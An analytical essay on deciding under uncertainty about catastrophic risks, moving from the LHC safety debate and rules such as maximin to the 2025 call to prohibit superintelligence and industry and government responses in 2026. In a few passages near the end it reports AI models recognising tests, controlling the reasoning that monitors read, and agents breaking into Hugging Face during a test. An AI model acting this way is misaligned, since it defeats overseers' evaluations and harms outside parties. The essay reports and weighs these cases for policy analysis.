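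Errors can enter an argument in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right but the model too simple, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded in 1954 with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

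A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. One influential estimate of the danger from strangelets at RHIC, less than two in a billion a year, relied on an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, more than a million times the estimated risk.

Ord and colleagues then calculated that, if society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths for the sake of the LHC experiment, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 6.5 million. They assumed, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. If it was flawed, the chance of disaster would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good grounds for confidence that it was that low. They concluded that the official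 report should not settle the question of the LHC's safety. Ord's own estimate, which Reason added to its article as a correction, was between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

### Objections to the estimate

According to Reason's reporter, Mangano responded angrily that he could apply a one in 1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord answered that the method was meant only for risks to humanity's existence. That limits where people need to use it, but does not by itself explain why it would not forbid dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is harmless either. Ord and colleagues argue in their paper that because nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two remote possibilities cancel out.

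The reply is sound for pencils but less helpful for the LHC, because critics had described ways the collisions could be dangerous and nobody had described a way that leaving the machine off could be. Describing a danger is much easier than showing that it is real, so a rule that treats every described danger as a serious possibility gives a lot of influence to people who are good at imagining dangers.

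Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate already close to zero can hardly go lower, so almost any correction raises it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, argues more carefully that someone who finds a flaw in an argument should return to whatever they would have believed without it. That may be 50 per cent for a candidate in a close election, but for one ticket in a lottery with a billion players it is still one in a billion, so doubts about the argument don't change the estimate in that case.

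The answer therefore depends on how dangerous the LHC would seem to someone who had never read the safety report. One in 1,000 seems high, because physicists had built a long series of increasingly powerful accelerators without harm, and the cosmic rays would still have struck all those stars even if somebody had miscalculated their effects. But one in a million would be no easier to defend, and in the earlier example it would lower the final answer from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula correctly shows that the report's own estimate is not enough, but using it requires a number that nobody can measure.

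Physics World goes further and calls this kind of argument a fallacy. It separates established probabilities, such as those of coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive or subjective" ones. The latter description fits the chance of disaster if the LHC argument is flawed. But leaving the second term out of the formula treats it as zero, which is also a subjective estimate and a bolder one. *Advancing Certainty*, another forum post, uses the LHC to argue that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. That may be true, and the formula provides no way to determine when they have gone too far.

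Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and readers should have accepted the report's estimate of one in a billion. The weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

These difficulties also arise outside physics. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to civilisation or human survival. In one case, two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

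A decision-maker can still reduce the chance of error without measuring it exactly. If a second, different argument reaches the same conclusion, both have to fail before the conclusion loses its support. The physicists' arguments about decay, charge and dense stars help in this way, although they share some physics and Mangano worked on all of them. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's review worked at CERN, so the review could have benefited from such a team.

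### Choosing without a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of whether at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. The probability is presumably above 0 per cent and below 100, but little more can be said about it.

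Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that this condition exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this would not mean that the dogs know how likely they are to be run over. He accepts, though, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a probability lies between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent.

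Suppose a country is considering a new pesticide against malaria mosquitoes that might poison people. The first two columns of figures below give the lives saved or lost each year compared with not using it.

| Option | If harmless | If poisonous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | +100 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| Use it in a few districts | +60 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
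| Do without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The expected value rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. If p is the probability that the pesticide is poisonous, using it everywhere has an expected value of 100 − 300p lives, and using it in a few districts has an expected value of 60 − 100p lives. Under this rule, the country should use the pesticide everywhere if p is below 20 per cent, in a few districts if p is between 20 and 60 per cent, and not at all if p is above 60 per cent.

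These are break-even probabilities, so the government can apply the rule without knowing p exactly. If its scientists agree that the chance of poisoning is between 1 and 5 per cent, then under the rule it should use the pesticide everywhere. Ord and colleagues' limit for the LHC, one in 6.5 million, is also a break-even probability. The dispute mattered because Ord's estimates were all above that limit, while Tegmark and Bostrom's figure was far below it.

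Expected value cannot settle the choice when the plausible range includes the break-even point. One suggestion is to treat the possibilities as equally likely. That gives a 50 per cent chance of poisoning, which makes limited use the best option. But somebody could divide "poisonous" into "poisonous to children" and "poisonous to everyone", making three possibilities. If the losses stayed the same, the chance of poisoning would rise to two in three, and the best option would be to do without the pesticide, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

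The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, and it implies that the country should do without the pesticide. Critics usually object that the rule ignores everything except the worst outcomes. If using the pesticide everywhere would save a million lives instead of 100, and the worst outcome stayed the same, the rule would still imply doing without it.

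Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Doing without the pesticide means a regret of 100 lives if it is harmless, and using it everywhere means a regret of 200 lives if it is poisonous. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is limited use.

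The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option that is then rejected can change the choice between the others. Suppose a company offers a second pesticide that would save 150 lives if the first is poisonous but cause 300 deaths if the first is harmless. Its largest regret is 400, so the country rejects it. Yet the offer raises the largest regret of limited use from 40 to 190, and that of using no pesticide from 100 to 150. The rule now recommends using no pesticide, although the rejected offer seems to give no reason to switch from limited use.

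### When maximin is reasonable

Sunstein has criticised maximin for years and still thinks that it has a place. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes exceptions in four situations:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is very improbable, but so bad that preventing it is worth the cost on average.
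- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends preventing the worst case, so maximin adds nothing. It makes a difference mainly in the other two, where Sunstein worries about how much prevention would cost or what benefits it would destroy. In his 2024 paper, he therefore says the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options offer roughly similar gains, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses.

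These conditions draw heavily on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1971 defended maximin as a rule for special circumstances. He limited it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Many economists objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose this way. Sunstein rejects that objection because the idea of risk aversion depends on probabilities that people in this position do not have.

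In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to make the precautionary principle more precise. Under the well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is hard to disagree with but gives little guidance about which measures to take. Other versions are so strict that they would stop almost everything. In his version, Gardiner recommends avoiding the worst case only when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

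Sunstein describes an example from Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. If they knew that A almost always paid out and B almost always led to a slap, they might well choose A.

One objection to Gardiner's principle is that it applies only where the answer is already obvious, because nobody needs a principle to recommend avoiding a possible catastrophe when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Gardiner thought that climate change satisfied the conditions, since the cost of cutting emissions was manageable compared with the possible harm. Sunstein replies that cutting emissions could still make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, and governments could hardly say they cared little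 about those effects.

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic also reintroduces probability. As Sunstein notes, a government that dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged it very unlikely. The principle would count against the LHC if the danger were realistic, because the outcome would be unacceptable and most people could live contentedly without knowing whether the Higgs boson exists, although physicists care about it a great deal. The physicists argued that the old stars show the danger is not realistic, and their case is strong enough that Gardiner's principle probably allows the experiment. The principle gives a clearer answer about mirror bacteria, because no comparable record exists and people would give up little by not making them.

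### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule for a smaller class of dangers. They accept the usual practice of weighing harm against benefits when a society can recover from the harm. If an action might cause global ruin, they think its proponents should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

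Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If people take the same independent risk p a total of n times, then:

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 0.1 per cent risk of ruin looks tolerable when someone takes it once. After 1,000 times, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and after 4,600 times it is about 99 per cent. A gambler can recover from losing a tenth of his money but not from losing all of it, because he then has to stop playing, however good the later bets would have been. A society that approves each small risk of ruin separately, because each looks reasonable, may therefore be following a policy that will almost certainly destroy it.

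This is a good reason to add up such risks before approving the next one. It does not show that repeatedly risking ruin must eventually be fatal, because the formula assumes that the risk is equally large every time. If each new risk is half the size of the last, starting at 0.1 per cent, the total stays below 0.2 per cent however many risks people take. The risks may also not be independent. Whether the LHC's collisions can make a dangerous black hole depends on the laws of physics, which do not change from day to day, so if they can, the danger would probably be greatest early on. Repeated releases of different organisms are closer to the gambler's position, since each species could bring a new danger.

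Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This is much less convincing than the argument about repeated risks. The Earth will not stay habitable for ever, so even the loss of humanity's whole future might be enormous without being infinite. Treating the harm as infinite also makes it impossible to compare two dangerous options. A 50 per cent chance of ruin and a one in a billion chance would have the same expected harm, although anyone would prefer the second. A government could choose whichever option has the lower chance of ruin, but it would then need the probabilities that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

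Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero so that their rule does not forbid everything. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so variations of that kind are very unlikely to destroy it. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument and has the same weakness, since nobody would be here to report it if the Earth had been destroyed. The argument also cannot be used to defend new technologies, because they have no natural record.

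They apply their rule to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great harm, but the harm stays fairly local and engineers have studied it for decades. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread, and people eat them all over the world. The difference is real, but an effect can spread without being ruinous. Cane toads spread across much of Australia without threatening life on Earth. Anyone who puts modified crops in the same class as extinction should have to describe, at least roughly, how the crops could cause it. Ten years later, Sunstein thought modified crops and nuclear power both looked dated as examples of dangers that justify extreme caution.

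### The worst case of doing nothing

These cautious rules all become harder to use when inaction is dangerous too. In the pesticide example, doing without the new pesticide looked safe only because the table listed no bad outcome for it. Suppose mosquitoes may become resistant to existing pesticides, in which case 300 more people would die each year without the new one. Doing without it now has the worst outcome of the three, so maximin rejects that option, even though the only change is that someone has thought of another way things could go badly.

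The result of a worst-case rule therefore depends heavily on who lists the outcomes. Opponents of a technology tend to describe what it might do, while supporters describe what might happen without it. Supporters of gene drives, for example, can point to malaria. Mangano tried a similar argument for the LHC when he told the Oxford conference that jeopardising scientific research would itself be "a global catastrophe", but few people would consider a missed discovery in physics as bad as the destruction of the Earth.

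Precautions can also use up money and attention needed elsewhere. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many less severe but quite likely dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that will almost certainly arrive. He also warns that a worst-case rule leaves out what he calls miracles, the small or unknown chances of extraordinary benefits. For example, blocking a new medicine because of the worst it could do might also prevent a cure.

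His conclusion is less hostile to precaution than these objections suggest. He argues that even without probabilities, regulators can often judge how bad each worst case is and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be unwise, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive. This advice is sensible when one worst case is clearly worse than the other, but it helps much less when both are catastrophic. People then have to judge, at least roughly, which is more likely.

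The LHC was an easier case, because inaction risked no catastrophe and waiting would have done little harm. A further year would have given an independent team time to attack the safety argument. The team would very probably have found nothing serious, but the check would have been worth the delay because the whole Earth was at stake. CERN did not plan such a delay, but nine days after the start-up a faulty electrical connection damaged the collider and set back the first collisions by about a year, to November 2009.

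## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe

CERN's physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but superintelligence has no comparable natural record. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the call on 22 October.

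### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support. By July 2026 it had about 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

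*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the early signatories. It also lists Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The worry is not confined to one political party, though most of the famous signatories have no expertise in AI.

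The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. That figure would include everyone who was unsure or wanted only modest rules, so 64 per cent is the better measure of support for a prohibition.

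The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the announcement requires only "most" tasks. AI abilities are uneven, so a model could meet the announcement's definition long before it met the statement's. A law would also need a limit that an inspector could apply before training finished, and the statement does not include one.

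The call also does not describe any test of safety, and the signatories seem to want different things. Bengio says that scientists must work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if someone misuses it. Hardly any useful technology meets that standard if it is taken literally, since a system that can design medicines can probably design poisons. Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, which sounds more like licensing a nuclear plant. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. By that definition, no evidence of safety could satisfy him, so the prohibition would be permanent.

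### The argument from unprovable safety

People who think complexity rules out advance proof of safety can reach the same demand by the following argument:

1. Advanced AI has emergent behaviour.
2. Nobody can therefore make a positive safety case for it in advance.
3. The worst outcome is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
4. Nobody should risk such an outcome.
5. Developers must therefore not build it yet.

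There is good evidence of emergent behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a message board that nobody had designed, and training on insecure code changed how a model answered questions about politics. But these behaviours are emergent only in the weak sense, as traffic jams are, so they could in principle be predicted.

The claim about safety cases therefore does not follow from emergence alone. The more modest claim that nobody can at present make a positive safety case for superintelligence is well supported. Developers struggle to make one even for current models, which sometimes recognise tests and can control the reasoning that monitors read. This is enough to justify the word "yet" in the conclusion. Replacing "yet" with "ever", on the grounds that complexity makes a safety case permanently impossible, would require a much stronger argument.

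The evidence about the worst outcome is largely expert opinion and theory. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of extinction say it is too uncertain to dismiss, not that it is likely.

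The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes two critics of a later survey of 2,778 researchers. One complained that people worried about extinction had funded and phrased it. The other complained that it asked how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Such surveys show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they cannot establish how large it is. Defenders of AI also cannot answer critics as physicists answered CERN's, by pointing to old stars that should not exist if the danger were real.

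The rule against risking ruin is a form of maximin, and the case for it depends on ruin being different from other losses. Druzin and colleagues defend a legal version, arguing that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty. But a government could meet that obligation with strict licensing, so their argument does not show that prohibition is necessary. Forgoing superintelligence may also risk extinction, for instance from a pandemic that it could have stopped. Anyone who accepts that has to compare the two risks.

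### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society should keep going as long as:

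value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < g/δ

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the AI adds 10 per cent a year to consumption and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the right side, growth divided by risk, is 10, and the society should start using the AI. As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises faster than their consumption, so the left side rises. When it reaches 10, the society should stop.

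How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion | Years of use (δ = 1%) | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted | Years of use (δ = 2%) |
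|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. On the scale Jones uses, well-being is 6 today and, at a risk aversion of 2, could never exceed 7, even with unlimited wealth. A society with that risk aversion should therefore refuse a gamble for unlimited wealth if the chance of extinction is above one in seven.

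Jones describes his two values for the yearly risk, 1 and 2 per cent, as "completely made up". At a risk aversion of 1, the best policy is 40 years of use under the lower value and none under the higher, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to proceed. The model is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Lashkari suggests allowing for people's dislike of unknown probabilities by choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. In Jones's example, someone who could not tell which of the two values was right would then never start.

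The results change if AI also lengthens lives. Jones finds that even large extinction risks can then be worth taking, because a cure for cancer saves lives just as avoiding extinction does, while more consumption is a poor substitute for being alive. Lashkari questions whether a society should count human extinction as no worse than the separate deaths of everyone alive.

A society could also spend more on reducing the danger. Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on the problem is justified, even with no weight on future generations. Lashkari notes that investment in AI was about 1 per cent of American national income. He also doubts that safety spending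 can be separated from the pace of development, because most proposed safety measures also affect that pace.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so his recent argument against long delays surprised some readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths.

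In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

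Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate with it, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. From his formula for the best date, it follows that people should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death at 2.5 per cent before superintelligence (m₀) and about 0.07 per cent after a successful launch (m₁). On these figures, if safety work cuts the risk that a launch kills everyone by a tenth each year, people should launch once that risk falls to about 19 per cent. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is about 3 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, the waits would be about nine years and four years respectively.

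These figures depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Using the current death rate lowers the acceptable risk in the slower case from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive would rise during a long delay as they grow old, but the simple model clearly overstates deaths in the first few years of waiting.

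Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, and that many living people care about those who come after them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom does not discuss. These are strong objections to treating the 97 per cent figure as advice. Bostrom agrees that his analysis does not settle policy, and in an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he recommends "not fixating too much" on the specific numbers.

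His more useful suggestion is about when to pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait a few months to a few years before full deployment.

This plan requires the system to be safe to keep and study before anyone has shown that it is safe to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when the company had not deployed them. A more capable system might do worse, and a pause before deployment would then come too late. Campaigners therefore have good reason to object to development as well as deployment.

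Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk would pass five such tests in a row about 59 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk about 33 per cent of the time, so the results would barely distinguish them. The model leaves out the possibility that a system recognises it is being tested.

### Learning from early attempts

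Holden Karnofsky argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. Researchers cannot study how much a future model would help someone build a biological weapon until such a model exists, and by then the danger may already be large. He concludes that companies should adopt imperfect safety rules early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. One example is an if-then commitment, a promise to add a particular safeguard if tests reveal a particular ability.

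Karnofsky defends the early release of safety practices, not of dangerous models. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they answer the questions they have listed as open. His approach is probably the best way to get workable rules within a few years, and it doesn't require anyone to predict every danger.

Karnofsky's method requires that early mistakes be survivable. Waymo could correct its cars after they drove into floodwater, but nobody could revise a safety rule after human extinction. Companies can also weaken their rules when they revise them, because a rule that looks easy to follow when the danger is distant may become harder to follow as the danger gets closer. Supporters of a prohibition can accept the method for ordinary models and still want a fixed limit on how far developers may go while they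 are learning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such a limit. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They regard attempts to keep powerful AI from most people as fragile, because the protection disappears once one developer breaks the rules. A ban could also concentrate the technology in a few companies or governments. They prefer resilience, in which societies prepare to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source, for example by protecting computer networks and requiring companies to report accidents.

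Resilience is useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong, and it suits harm of the kind Hugging Face suffered. It is much less helpful against a rapid extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an outcome is implausible because people will keep control of what AI systems may do. Their case against prohibition depends on that judgement, and it does not show how a society could be resilient if the judgement were wrong. In any case, governments can strengthen their defences while restricting the most dangerous development.

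### If a rival builds it anyway

A ban that only the cautious obey might be worse than none, since superintelligence would then be built by whoever cared least about safety. Bostrom suggests that work could move underground or to less cooperative countries, or that a ban might exempt the military, which would then develop AI in secret. He adds that researchers might keep improving chips and algorithms during a pause, which would make progress after it sudden and harder to manage.

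The usual reply is that the statement asks everyone to stop, not just the most careful company. Each developer can point to the others as its reason for continuing, so all could carry on even if all would rather stop. An agreement that each could check would solve that problem. Training a frontier model currently takes large data centres that are hard to hide. Bostrom himself suggests that American and Chinese projects could temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors verified that their biggest centres were idle.

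A lasting ban would be harder to enforce than a short pause. As algorithms improve, developers can do the same training with fewer chips, and Bostrom warns that superintelligence might eventually run on consumer hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people, and he fears that a permanent system of control could make governments more totalitarian. These are serious objections to a ban with no end date, but they hardly apply to a verified pause of a year or two.

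### Whether anyone could satisfy the demand

In 2024 Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to make such demands more definite, called affirmative safety. A regulator would set limits on particular risks, and the developer of a high-risk system would have to show that the risks from its work stayed below those limits. Its evidence could include the model's behavior, internal workings and training. The developer would also have to show that it could protect the model from theft and respond to an emergency.

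This replaces a vague scientific consensus with a decision by a named authority, but the authority still has to choose the limit. The standard of 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and colleagues considered for the collider would now allow about a one in eight million chance of extinction. Under Bostrom's simple model, a chance of nearly one in five would be acceptable. No known method could show that superintelligence meets the collider standard, because testing cannot show that failures are that rare and nobody understands the models well enough to rule them out. If the limit were a few per cent, evidence about the models' internals and training might one day persuade most experts that superintelligence meets it.

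The ban could be temporary, but a strict enough limit would make it permanent. Any consensus on safety would have to form while the ban was in force, from evidence about weaker systems. The more that new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, the less useful this evidence is for predicting what the next models will do. Supporters who stress this emergence most therefore make their own condition for lifting the ban the hardest to meet.

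The requirement for public support could also keep a ban in place after scientists were satisfied. Bostrom points out that people often put off a frightening step that they intend to take eventually. They could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. A ban that expired unless governments renewed it would reduce this danger, but campaigners would reasonably worry that governments would let it expire for commercial reasons.

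Kolt and colleagues instead think regulators should intervene on incomplete evidence when harm could spread rapidly through connected systems. The harm from delay then multiplies, while the burden of acting early usually grows by addition. For example, if a harm doubles every month, waiting six months makes it 64 times as large, while keeping an extra safeguard for six months is only six times the burden of keeping it for one. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard when early results reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report.

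Their reasoning is persuasive for the measures they have in mind, such as extra safeguards on a model connected to critical infrastructure. It is weaker for a worldwide prohibition, which could also do more harm the longer it lasts if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits. They give no numerical threshold and leave applying their ideas to particular cases to later work. Their approach supports acting early, but a regulator could not use it to decide when the evidence is strong enough to forbid a project or good enough to allow it.

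### Developers and governments in late 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the publication Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change puts the argument about rivals into practice and shows how little the public can rely on a promise that a company is free to rewrite.

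In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

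The February and September positions are consistent, since a company that will not stop alone has good reason to want an agreement. But pacing development falls far short of prohibiting it, and OpenAI's training pauses were also temporary. Earlier appeals are not encouraging either. Druzin and colleagues note that nobody paused after an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month halt.

Governments were no closer to a prohibition. Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help with a future agreement but did not limit development. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Druzin and colleagues say it does not directly address extinction.

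Semafor reports that the White House has asked frontier developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so that officials can assess cybersecurity risks. The White House does not plan to publish the details of the assessment. Semafor's columnist says there is little expectation that anyone can certify a model as safe, because safety evaluations depend on knowledge gained from past mistakes. He thinks the government will benefit mainly from learning early what the models can do. Officials could use that knowledge to prepare their defences, but the developer will already have built the model by the time they assess it.
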